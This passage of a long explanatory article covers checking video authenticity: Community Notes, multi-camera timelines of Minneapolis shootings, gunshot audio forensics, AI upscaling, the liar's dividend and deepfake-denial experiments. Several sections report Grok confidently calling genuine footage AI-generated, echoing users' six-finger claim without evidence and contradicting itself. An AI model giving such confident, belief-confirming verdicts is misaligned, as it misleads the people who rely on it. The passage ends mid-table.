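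Some notes also depend on chatbots. Contributors link to Grok's replies as evidence that footage is AI-generated, and the program behind most of the displayed notes also uses versions of Grok. A note and a Grok reply that agree may therefore share the same error. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast on images from the notes, it correctly identified 52% of the AI images but also flagged 21% of the real ones as AI-generated.

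The lack of a note on a post is only weak evidence that the post is true. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, only 3.3% had a displayed note. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had judged false and 1.6% of those it had judged true. At those rates, finding no note would lower a 50% chance that a post is false to only 49%, while finding one would raise it to 81%. Mistakes by Grok probably make notes look less informative here than they are. The system also can't confirm that footage is genuine, because X never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate, however highly people rate them. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample.

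Chatbots are much faster than crowds. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that in spring 2025 Grok typically replied within three minutes, while the first note rated helpful came 21 hours after the post. By early 2026, Grok's typical reply took 59 seconds. But the median reply in the 2025 sample had only 44 views, whereas a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post.

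Notes seem to slow the spread of posts that receive them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted combination of posts that had been spreading similarly but never had a note displayed. Notes reduced later reposts by 46%, with larger effects on posts containing images or video and on those where the note-writer raised concerns about altered media.

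But over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the expected reposts came before the note. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study that found a 61% average reduction in spread, but also a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Late notes could explain some of the difference.

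Replies to a post can provide leads much sooner. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the first reply that corrects a misleading post with reasoning or evidence typically appears within about six minutes, and posts with multimedia attract more such replies. A reply may link to an older copy of the video, but a stranger's word doesn't settle whether the footage is real.

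## Using several recordings to test an account of events

When several people film an event, investigators can combine the recordings into one timeline and use it to check each statement that officials or witnesses later make.

In January 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti and wounded Julio Sosa-Celis in three separate shootings. GBH (2026) counted all three among at least five shootings in which video later contradicted immigration officials' first accounts.

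### Building a timeline from separate clips

In *How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials*, Scheffler (2026), who leads the New York Times's Visual Investigations team, says the newspaper used six bystander videos of the Pretti shooting and about a dozen more from before and after it. Such clips often last only a few seconds and show only part of the scene, so the team looks for moments that more than one camera recorded.

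Investigators first check that the clips come from different people, because several uploads may be copies of one recording. They use geolocation to place each camera on a map, then align the clips by a shared sound or movement, such as a shout or a fall. If a shout comes 12 seconds into one clip and 47 seconds into another, the first clip started 35 seconds later. Once investigators know the time of day in one clip, they can work it out for the others.

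Timings based on sound need a correction for distance. Sound travels about 343 metres a second in mild weather, so a phone 100 metres further from a shout than another records it about 0.3 seconds later. This delay hardly matters for an argument lasting minutes, but it can change the apparent order of events a fraction of a second apart.

The last step is to split the account into statements that can be tested against the footage. "He approached officers with a gun", for example, contains one claim about who moved towards whom and another about what he was holding. At the Times, several people examine the same footage and check one another's work, partly to guard against confirmation bias.

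### Locating gunshots by sound

Sound alone can sometimes show how many people were shooting. After a gunman fired at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, journalists sent recordings to Robert Maher, an audio forensics specialist at Montana State University. Thirteen bystanders' phones had captured all ten audible shots. In *Audio Forensic Interpretation of the Trump Rally Assassination Attempt (July 13, 2024)*, Maher (2025) compared the time between shots.

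recorded gap = true gap + (distance to second shot − distance to first shot) ÷ speed of sound

When two shots come from the same place, their sound travels the same distance to any given phone, so every phone records the same gap between them. The gap usually varies from phone to phone if the shots come from different places. Two of the phones were about 150 metres apart.

| Shot | Seconds after the first shot, northern phone | Seconds after the first shot, south-eastern phone | Difference |
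|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 4.329 | 4.317 | 0.012 |
| Eighth | 5.104 | 5.085 | 0.019 |
| Ninth | 5.869 | 5.801 | 0.068 |
| Tenth | 15.927 | 15.794 | 0.133 |

The timing of the first eight shots differed by no more than 0.02 seconds between recordings, the time sound takes to travel about seven metres. Audio compression and small movements of the phones could explain differences of that size. Across all 13 recordings, the timing of the ninth shot varied by more than 0.2 seconds and that of the tenth by more than 0.4. Maher concluded that the first eight shots came from one place and the other two from two different places. Physical evidence and witnesses later confirmed that the gunman had fired eight times and law enforcement officers twice.

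Maher also estimated how far away the gunman was. A supersonic bullet creates a shock wave that reaches a microphone near its path before the sound of the gun does, and the delay between the two grows with the gun's distance from the microphone.

distance = delay ÷ (1 ÷ speed of sound − 1 ÷ speed of bullet)

The microphones on Trump's lectern recorded a delay of 0.217 seconds between the crack of the passing bullet and the sound of the gunshot. With sound travelling at 350 metres a second in the heat and an assumed bullet speed of 800 metres a second, the estimated distance to the gunman is 135 metres. He was on a roof about 130 metres away. The estimate was this close partly because the assumed bullet speed was a good guess. A speed of 600 metres a second would have given 182 metres, and 900 would have given 124.

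### Why independent angles are hard to fake

Maher argues that anyone who produced a recording with a different sequence of shots would have struggled to explain why it differed from so many consistent ones. Copying the real sequence would also have been difficult. The gaps before the last two shots depend on where the phone was, so a forger would have needed to know where all three shooters stood.

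Similarly, someone who edits a gun into a man's hand in one clip has to account for every other camera that could have filmed that hand, including cameras whose owners haven't posted anything yet.

In the earlier invented example, fakes that were easy to make reduced a video's likelihood ratio to 10, and one video raised the chance that an event happened from 10% to 53%. A second independent video with the same ratio would raise it to 92%, and a third to more than 99%. Multiplying the ratios this way is wrong if the same person could have forged all three videos. Investigators therefore try to contact the people who filmed, and check whether any of them appear in each other's footage.

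### What the recordings showed about Alex Pretti

Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, was carrying a handgun, and Minneapolis's police chief said he had a permit for it. About two and a half hours after the shooting on 24 January, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that Pretti had "approached" Border Patrol officers with the gun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, said that Pretti had attacked officers and described him as "brandishing". FactCheck.org compared these statements with several news organisations' analyses in *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026).

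ABC News used six videos to build *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* (Vinick, Looft and colleagues, 2026). About three minutes before the first shot, Pretti was holding up a phone, apparently to film officers. At 9:00:50 an officer pepper-sprayed him and then seemed to pull him into the street. By 9:01:02 three officers were holding him down. About 11 seconds later, an officer in a grey jacket appeared to take a gun from Pretti's waist and came out of the struggle holding it. The shooting started almost immediately afterwards. Maher analysed the sound in this case too, and counted ten shots in less than five seconds.

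These clock times are approximate because the intervals in ABC's timeline put the first shot between 9:01:13 and 9:01:16. The order of events doesn't depend on the exact times. CBS News' *In Alex Pretti's killing, a sharp contrast* (2026) describes footage in which the officer is already leaving with the gun when the first shots are fired.

| What officials said | What the recordings showed | What stayed uncertain |
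|---|---|---|
| Pretti approached officers with a handgun | He had a phone in his right hand and nothing in his left; one video seems to show officers approaching him | What happened before the earliest clips |
| He brandished the gun | No recording shows him holding it; an officer took it from his waistband | When officers learned that he had it |
| He violently resisted when officers tried to disarm him | He seemed to resist as they forced him down, but then appeared to be under their control | How much he struggled underneath them |
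| He wanted to "massacre" officers | Nothing he did on video supports this | His intentions |

The recordings couldn't show what the officers who fired believed. They shouted that Pretti had a gun about eight seconds after pinning him, which suggests they may not have known before. The Washington Post couldn't tell whether they realised a colleague had taken the gun. After the shooting, one officer searched Pretti's clothes and asked where the gun was, so at least one person there didn't know it had been taken. Scheffler writes that investigators often can't establish why someone acted as they did.

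The government's preliminary review said that Pretti had resisted arrest before two officers shot him, but it left out the most serious earlier allegations, of an attack or a threat with a weapon, according to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*. Nine months later, no footage of Pretti brandishing a gun or attacking officers had emerged, *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (Biesecker and VanCleave, 2026) reports. That absence is evidence against the official account, because several agents had body-camera video, and a department that published a photo of the gun within hours had good reason to publish video of Pretti brandishing it. But agencies sometimes withhold footage during an investigation, which makes this evidence weaker.

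### When people read the same video differently

FactCheck.org wrote that Pretti appeared to resist as agents forced him down, but a witness said in a sworn statement that it didn't look as if he was trying to resist. A man who has just been pepper-sprayed may brace himself against a fall, which can look much like resisting arrest on video.

Who fired the first shot is also disputed. Rob Doar, a gun-rights lawyer in Minnesota, watched the videos and thought it "highly likely" that the officer in the grey jacket had accidentally fired Pretti's pistol while carrying it away, Michigan News Source reported. The Times instead saw another agent aim at Pretti's back and apparently fire. According to *New Video Adds Context to the Death of Alex Pretti* (2026), the accident theory is speculation until investigators release ballistic findings.

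The method that separated the shooters in Butler would probably not settle this. If the two agents stood two metres apart, the gap between their shots would differ by at most about 0.012 seconds from one phone to another. That is less than the variation among shots from a single place in Butler. Recognising the pistol by its sound would also be difficult, because Maher found appreciable differences between ten shots from the same gun, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

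Analysts can also disagree because they start their timelines at different points. CBS News said Pretti wasn't interacting with officers until one of them knocked down a woman nearby. ABC's timeline shows an officer apparently pushing Pretti towards the pavement more than two minutes earlier.

Older footage can add to the confusion. Within days of the shooting, videos appeared of a clash between Pretti and federal agents about a week earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the president's son Donald Trump Jr. shared one with the sarcastic comment "Just a peaceful legal observer", while a lawyer for Pretti's parents said the clash didn't justify the killing. The earlier videos are evidence of how Pretti had behaved towards agents before, but they can't show what he did on 24 January.

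In the Good case, the main dispute is over what the movements meant. Bystander video shows Good's car starting to pull forward and an officer in front of it firing at the windshield, then firing twice more about an arm's length from the open driver's window. Federal officials called this self-defence, according to *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (Schoenbaum, 2026). Video can help establish where the officer stood for each shot, but whether the officer reasonably feared for their life is a further judgement, which could differ between the first shot and the later two.

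### Identifying an object

A genuine photo can mislead if people misidentify what it shows. Interceptors fired at incoming missiles also drop debris, so a real photo of a fragment, like the one from outside a school that The New York Times investigated in March 2026, might not show the attacker's missile.

To identify a fragment, experts can compare its shape, fittings and markings with pictures of known weapons. Its size can also rule some weapons out. Suppose a 40-centimetre paving slab spans 200 pixels in a photo, so each pixel covers 2 millimetres. A complete ring of missile casing on the slab that measures 260 pixels across would be 52 centimetres wide, too wide for a missile with a 30-centimetre body. This method works only if the slab and the casing are about equally far from the camera.

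Analysts said the gun the officer carried away in the Pretti footage appeared to match the one in the DHS photo. That resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because Pretti's pistol seems to have been a version of the SIG Sauer P320, which many civilians and law enforcement agencies use. An officer's own gun might look similar at a distance. The footage of the officer going into the struggle without a visible weapon, and then taking one from Pretti's waist, is much better evidence of whose gun it was.

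### Why AI enhancement can't identify anyone

People are tempted to sharpen blurry frames with AI. Suppose a face in security footage measures 12 by 12 pixels, and a model enlarges it to 96 by 96. The camera supplied 144 pixels and the new picture has 9,216, so the model has to fill in about 98% of the detail, based on what faces in its training data usually look like. Many different faces would produce the same blur, and the model draws one that fits.

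When a person wears a mask, the camera records almost nothing about their mouth and chin, so a model asked to remove the mask would draw much the same chin whoever was wearing it. The invented chin therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't help identify the person. The eyes and forehead may help, but they are already visible in the original.

People used AI to "unmask" the officer who killed Renee Good and to clean up security footage of the man suspected of killing the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Poynter (2026) reports that such pictures fuel conspiracy theories and waste police time on false leads. A sheriff's office in Utah promoted one as a "much clearer image of the suspect" in the Kirk case. It later admitted that AI seemed to have altered the picture, and that this could distort glasses, shirt designs and skin. The public might use these details to recognise someone.

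Detectors offer little protection, since nearly all the ones tested in the benchmark of circulating images classified one AI-enhanced picture as real. A news organisation that needs to show an enhanced picture can put it beside the original and mark the invented part, as NPR did with the "unmasked" officer.

Brightening a whole frame, or carefully combining several frames of the same object, is safer than using an AI model to fill in detail, because these methods use light that the camera recorded. Another person's recording is better still. The Times could say that Pretti was holding a phone because a bystander's video showed it clearly. An AI model given a dark blur in someone's hand might draw either a phone or a gun.

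### Missing and withheld footage

Some events are recorded from fewer angles, which leaves investigators less to compare and a forger fewer details to match. Abu-Fadel cites Alison Killing of the Financial Times, who says there is far less publicly available footage from Iran and Gaza than from the wars in Syria and Ukraine. Satellite images can sometimes fill a gap, but that is harder now that Planet Labs has stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East.

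New footage can also change an analysis that seemed finished. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander videos and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its investigation when more videos appeared, though it kept its overall assessment.

In Minnesota, the federal government controls much of the missing evidence. It began giving state prosecutors body-camera video and other material in July 2026, but Schoenbaum reports that it stopped soon afterwards. In October the state was still seeking recordings of important interviews and the phones of the officers involved in the Good and Pretti shootings, and nobody had been charged over either death.

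Footage can help test an account only if someone watches it. The agent who shot Sosa-Celis said three people had beaten him with a shovel and a broom for about three minutes before he fired. Londoño, Smith and colleagues report in *Newly Obtained Video of Minneapolis Shooting Undermines ICE Account* that the video shows a struggle with two men lasting about 12 seconds, with no sustained shovel attack. Minneapolis's police chief said the federal government had access to the video within hours. Prosecutors charged Sosa-Celis and a housemate anyway, and didn't watch it until nearly three weeks later. They then asked a judge to dismiss the charges.

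## When genuine footage is called fake

Footage can disprove a false account only if people accept that it is genuine. Poynter reports that after real video emerged of an earlier clash between Alex Pretti and federal agents, many people replying on social media insisted that AI had made it. Some people who make such accusations know the footage is real and want others to doubt it, while others sincerely believe they have spotted a fake.

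### Deliberate denial and sincere suspicion

Someone caught on a genuine recording can knowingly dismiss it as fake by pointing out that convincing deepfakes exist. They don't have to make a fake or show that anyone else did. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this tactic the liar's dividend, a term that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) dates to 2018. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* adds that the person's supporters can make the same denial.

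Calling genuine footage a deepfake is a plausible excuse only to people who know about deepfakes, so warnings about fakes can make that excuse more believable. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% correctly picked out the single fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video, so they suspected at least one genuine video.

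A false denial can also fail to convince people. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of his conversation with other political figures, but the recording was genuine. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted the statement and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have imitated the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as generators improve.

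Mohamed compared this with an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust of the post, but only a tenth of the reasons people gave involved AI. The most common reason was distrust of the presenter, and some commenters accepted the recording but defended the army's conduct. Mohamed concludes that people judged both recordings more by their politics and their opinion of the source than by any skill at detecting AI. The most-liked comments aren't a random sample, so the percentages don't show what Sudanese people in general thought.

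Someone who rejects footage for political reasons may still sincerely believe that it is fake, so fact-checkers can report that the accusation is false without calling the accuser a liar. But the person in the recording usually knows whether the event happened. Ardol had taken part in the conversation, so could hardly have been honestly mistaken about it.

Suspicion is sometimes reasonable. In January 2026 the White House shared a photo of an arrested protester that someone had altered to add tears and darken her skin. After a deadly strike in February on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that AFP found the picture very likely AI-generated. The strike was real, but the picture gave people a reason to doubt later pictures from the same account.

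### Whether false denials work

The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for office.

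In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a text version based on the transcript. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement calling the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

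| Experiment | What the denial stressed | Change in support, text | Change in support, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Uncertainty | +0.19 | No clear effect |
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Opponents | +0.15 | No clear effect |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Uncertainty | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Opponents | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An increase of 0.2 would put the average person who saw the denial above about 58% of those who saw no response. In the 2021 experiment, the share of readers who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denials of text stories even gained some support from people who favoured the other party.

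Mentioning fakes may add little to an ordinary denial. In another experiment, with 2,996 people, a false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. It raised support by only 0.06 more than a simple denial, a difference that could be due to chance. The denials also had mixed effects on belief. In the experiment with the most direct question about whether the politician had made the remark, 44% of people who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. The earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, showed no clear change. The same researchers found that a fact check could eliminate the politician's gains.

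The difference between text and video is less certain than the table suggests. In 2021 it was barely statistically significant. The wording of the denials also differed. Politicians in the text version said the story was untrue, while those in the video version said the video was a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues point out that the deepfake claim may be harder to believe because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

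By November 2022, blaming opponents did help politicians who had been caught on video. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, which may have made the denial more plausible. But the second experiment also took place just after an election and recruited people through a different company, so greater awareness may not be the reason.

A newer experiment found a large effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German speakers, mostly students, a real clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They read that the politician was allegedly drunk, and then read an invented statement either apologising or calling the video a deepfake. The politicians' leadership ratings averaged about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and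 3.0 after the apology.

An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which probably lowers the rating by itself. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it can't show how much of the gap came from that admission rather than the lie. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference came from participants' greater suspicion that the video was manipulated, so most of the benefit didn't depend on convincing people that it was fake. Even after reading an apology, participants rated one of the videos close to "undecided" on whether it had been manipulated.

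These results make it unsafe to assume that genuine video is still harder to deny convincingly than text, but they don't show that the difference has disappeared, because the German experiment didn't test text. The experiment took place in early 2024, before Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 made realistic AI video widely available, so people may now be more willing to believe someone who calls genuine footage fake.

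### Netanyahu's six fingers

On 12 March 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held his first press conference since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. A blurry freeze-frame from the video seemed to show a sixth finger on his right hand, and one X post about it received nearly five million views. People concluded that AI had generated the video and that Netanyahu must therefore be dead.

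A single frame can't show whether an apparent finger is real, and even a proven fake wouldn't establish that its subject had died. A government might also fake an address if its leader were ill or hiding. Tuquero (2026) checked the full recording for *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* and found five fingers on each hand. Light on part of the palm had probably created the illusion of a sixth. Netanyahu had also spoken with reporters over a video link, and several news organisations had covered the event.

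Grok then told X users that the footage was AI-generated, citing the six fingers, according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. People took Grok's answer as confirmation, but they should have given it no weight, because Grok had repeated the claim they already believed without adding evidence.

On 15 March (the date given in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, 2026), Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers now objected that the coffee didn't move, that the cup stayed full after a large sip, and that a jacket pocket seemed to jump. Coffee stains also vanished at a clear cut between two shots. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies war footage, told BOOM that when people were shown they were wrong about the fingers, they moved on to the next supposed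 clue.

Anyone who searches a genuine video for long enough will probably find something odd. Suppose a genuine compressed clip contains 30 details that a viewer might inspect, each with an independent 5% chance of looking wrong. About 79% of such clips would contain at least one oddity. If 95% of fakes did too, finding an oddity would raise the chance that a clip is fake from 50% to only 55%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the viewers were wrong to count oddities without considering how often genuine videos contain them.

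Some people shared a detector's score for the café video, "96.9 percent AI-generated", though other tools classified it as genuine. People who cited only this score were treating it as a probability and also choosing the evidence that suited them. If five tools each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine videos, and their errors were independent, a genuine video would have a 41% chance of being flagged by at least one. Anyone who tries several tools should therefore report all the results.

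Grok called the café video a deepfake too. The Logical Indian reports that Grok called another of Netanyahu's videos AI-generated satire in one reply and authentic footage in another. A user who saw only one of those replies couldn't have known how unreliable it was.

BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used tools that examine lip movements, face swaps, pixel patterns and the way a person moves. Some tools flagged the area around the cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and the jacket. Phone portrait mode probably explained the blurred background and smooth skin. All three teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic.

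Netanyahu also posted a video of an outdoor meeting with members of the public. A ring was visible in some frames and missing in others, and X displayed a Community Note that cited the ring and called the footage fake. A ring covers only a few pixels in a video like this, so compression can easily erase it for a few frames. People who trusted the note wrongly assumed that because its raters agreed, they understood video compression.

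In another video, Netanyahu appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. Some users claimed that Netanyahu's ears didn't match older pictures, but lenses and camera angles change the apparent shape of an ear. For the theory that Netanyahu was dead to be true, Huckabee would also have to be fake or be helping to hide the death. New evidence should have made the theory less likely, but its supporters kept adding people to the supposed plot.

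Many of these people were probably sincere, but others stood to gain from the rumour. Mediaweek quotes a BBC report that hardline Iranian media amplified the false claims and that AI-generated pictures of Netanyahu after a supposed air strike had millions of views.

### Real footage of Iran's protests

Iranian protesters had faced similar accusations a few weeks earlier, with much more at stake. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how defenders of the government dismissed videos of its deadly crackdown as fake, old or AI-generated. Independent investigators had used forensic analysis, geolocated videos and hospital records to confirm mass casualties. These defenders demanded impossible proof of each reported killing but accepted official denials without checking them.

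The accusation was easier to believe because some protest footage was misleading. The fact-checking organisation Misbar (2026) found that one clip circulating around the new year showed protests in the city of Sanandaj in October 2022. But one miscaptioned clip is hardly evidence against a different video that investigators have matched to its street and date.

People on the other side made the same mistake. Chopra reports that social media users falsely accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated image of a large crowd in Tehran celebrating the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. A large crowd of supporters can embarrass a government's opponents, just as footage of a killing can embarrass the government.

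### Why pixels can't prove a photo real

The experts called the café video "very likely" authentic because examining the picture alone could not make them certain. A digital photo is a grid of numbers, and a program can produce any such grid. Sometimes an image generator reproduces a photo from its training data exactly. A test based only on the pixels must give the same answer for the original and the copy, so it will be wrong about one of them.

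*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with software that tests whether any known generator could have made a photo. The software runs a generator backwards to find a starting point that might produce the photo, then runs it forwards and compares the result with the original. If the copy is close, the software declines to certify the photo, because someone could have generated it. If none of the tested generators makes a close copy, the software certifies the photo as authentic relative to those generators. The researchers set the threshold for closeness so that at most 1% of generated test images would receive a certificate.

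In a test of the method on 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of them (37.2%), but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79 (at most 2.63%).

| Generator used for the test | Real photos certified | Generated images certified | Chance that a certified image is real, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | 37.2% | 1% | 97% |
| From 2024 | 2.63% | 1% | 72% |

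The last column assumes that all the Reddit images were genuine and that exactly 1% of generated images were certified. With the newer generators, even a certificate is fairly weak evidence that a photo is real. Failing to get one is almost no evidence that it is fake, since more than 97% of the real photos also fail.

The method also requires full access to a generator's internal workings, which companies don't give for their closed models. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo can make tiny changes that stop the software from certifying it. Because of these limits, authentication has to rely partly on evidence from outside the picture.

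### How WITNESS's rapid response force works

WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to help journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders who lacked access to forensic experts. They submit suspicious video or audio, and specialists examine it and explain their conclusions. In a pilot, about 40 academic and commercial experts analysed dozens of clips and investigated six important cases in depth, according to GIJN. WITNESS set up its first regional force in Brazil for the October 2026 elections, according to its *News and Events*.

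The experts often have to correct or supplement the software. WITNESS reports that advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed, partly because of heavy compression and a lack of suitable training data. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a legal case in Georgia in which a tool flagged a video presented as evidence against protesters. The experts found that the tool was reacting to blurred areas and a red circle that an editor had added to draw attention to part of the scene.

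With audio, the team has to establish who is speaking as well as whether AI was involved, because a recording of a human impersonator would show no trace of AI. Experts compare the recording with genuine samples of the person's voice. In a case about the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team also generated an AI version of his voice and compared it with the suspect recording. In another case, a Spanish-speaking linguist used rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic.

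WITNESS doesn't appear to have published the share of its cases that proved authentic. Wojciak and anlen, who both work there, write that false accusations of AI use are rising even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures. That share would be hard to apply elsewhere anyway, since people send WITNESS unusually difficult cases.

### Defending genuine footage

The best way to defend a real recording is to gather evidence that would be hard to fake. Human rights groups expect opponents to call some of their footage AI-generated, so they now have some of it authenticated before anyone challenges it, while witnesses are still easy to reach and the original file still exists.

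Fact-checkers first ask the person who recorded the footage for the original file, in which they can often see what caused an apparent sixth finger or missing ring. They can then publish the file's hash so anyone can check later whether the file has changed. A matching hash doesn't prove the file was genuine to begin with, but if the hash was published within minutes of the event, a forger would have had almost no time to copy details from other people's pictures.

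**Recordings from other angles**, made by different people, are usually the strongest evidence that footage is genuine. At Netanyahu's press conference, the reporters on the video link could have compared their own recordings with the official one. During an internet blackout, other recordings may not be available until people can get online or leave the country.

Matching footage to the place where it was reportedly filmed helps rebut a claim that it comes from another city, but does little to rebut a claim that it was made with AI. A detail that shows the date helps against the AI claim only if it is something a forger couldn't have copied, which wasn't true of the newspaper page in the McConnell photo.

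Witnesses can supply facts that no camera recorded. Staff at the Sataf café could say whether Netanyahu had been there, when he came and who else was in the room. It is best to interview them separately and ask what happened before showing them the video, so they don't just repeat what it shows. Their accounts are stronger if they are backed by something checkable, such as a receipt or a customer's photo.

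Fact-checkers also need to **ask the accuser for specific evidence**, starting with which recording is fake and which part of it. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but didn't say which ones. Some riot images may well have been fake, but nobody could check his claim without knowing which images he meant, and it could cast doubt on all the genuine footage.

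The next thing to check is how the accuser knows the recording is fake. Ardol argued that the politicians' voices were publicly available and that AI could imitate them. That is true of almost any politician, so it gave no reason to think anyone had faked this recording.

A bare denial is weak evidence because guilty people have a reason to make it too. As an invented example, suppose 98% of people shown in a damaging fake would call it fake, and so would 70% of people shown in a damaging genuine recording. A denial would then raise the chance that the recording is fake from 50% to only 58%. It would be stronger evidence only if people caught on genuine recordings usually admitted it.

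A real victim of a deepfake can sometimes offer better evidence, such as the original video that the forger altered or proof that they were somewhere else. Fact-checkers need to follow up such evidence even if the person offering it has lied before. A lack of such evidence doesn't prove that the footage is genuine, because the victim of a fully generated scene has no original to produce and may not remember where they were on an unspecified day.

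## Weighing the evidence and publishing a verdict

A fact-checker usually finishes a check with several pieces of evidence, few of which would settle the matter alone. They have to judge how strong the evidence is as a whole, then word the verdict so that readers don't take it to mean more than it does.

### What fact-checkers relied on

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recorded the kinds of evidence used in each of Full Fact's 112 articles about confirmed or suspected AI content. They found an average of about three kinds per article.

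| Evidence | Items | Share of 112 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible glitches | 68 | 61% | A soldier with three hands |
| Conflict with known facts | 63 | 56% | Maduro wearing the wrong clothes |
| Missing corroboration | 60 | 54% | A destroyed satellite that nobody reported |
| Likeness to earlier fakes | 47 | 42% | Invented fines with the same backgrounds and style of voiceover |
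| Watermarks | 36 | 32% | SynthID |
| Testimony from those concerned | 32 | 29% | A retailer denying that an offer is real |
| Expert analysis | 19 | 17% | Hany Farid's opinion |
| The account's record | 18 | 16% | Earlier posts by the same account |
| Admission by the account | 11 | 10% | An account that says it used AI |

The three most common kinds of evidence don't require forensic software. The strongest kind, a watermark, was available for fewer than a third of the items.

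Some of this evidence has little to do with AI. One picture supposedly showed a satellite that an Iranian missile had brought down. Such an attack would probably have left debris in space that companies and governments could detect, so the lack of reports of any is good evidence that the attack never happened, though it doesn't show what software someone used to make the picture.

This helps explain how Full Fact could publish all 112 articles even though only 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved and another 13 said it "almost certainly" was.

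### Disproving a claim without settling how someone made the footage

Many of the items were fake government announcements, such as a £15 "clean water levy". A fact-checker can disprove a claim like this by asking the department responsible and looking for the charge in official documents. That is enough to tell readers whether they will have to pay. The answer is the same whether the voice in the video came from an AI model or a human impersonator, so the fact-checker doesn't need to wait for an audio expert who may never reach a conclusion.

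The origin of the footage matters more when nothing else could confirm or refute the claim. If a leaked recording seems to show a politician accepting a bribe in private, no public document will prove that the conversation didn't happen. The verdict then depends largely on whether the recording is authentic.

Proving that AI made a video can also leave the claim unsettled. On 16 November 2026, an Instagram account posted a video of severe damage to the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, and said a drone attack had completely blocked traffic. Payne (2026) checked the video for Lead Stories and found a SynthID watermark. A commercial detector scored it 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, the bridge's structure didn't match an Associated Press photo, and the damage changed between shots. These findings leave almost no doubt that the video was fake, but they don't establish whether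 drones damaged the real bridge or stopped traffic.

### Combining the results of several checks

As with several videos of one event, a fact-checker can combine independent checks by multiplying the starting odds by each likelihood ratio. Suppose a video frame has a 24% chance of involving AI, as in the earlier examples, or odds of about 0.32 to 1. The fact-checker finds no watermark, and the best detector in the benchmark of circulating images classifies the frame as real. Then a second recording turns up, shot by a stranger from another angle. Assume that such a recording is 20 times as likely to turn up if the first one is genuine as if AI was involved.

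| Evidence, in order | Likelihood ratio for AI | Chance of AI afterwards |
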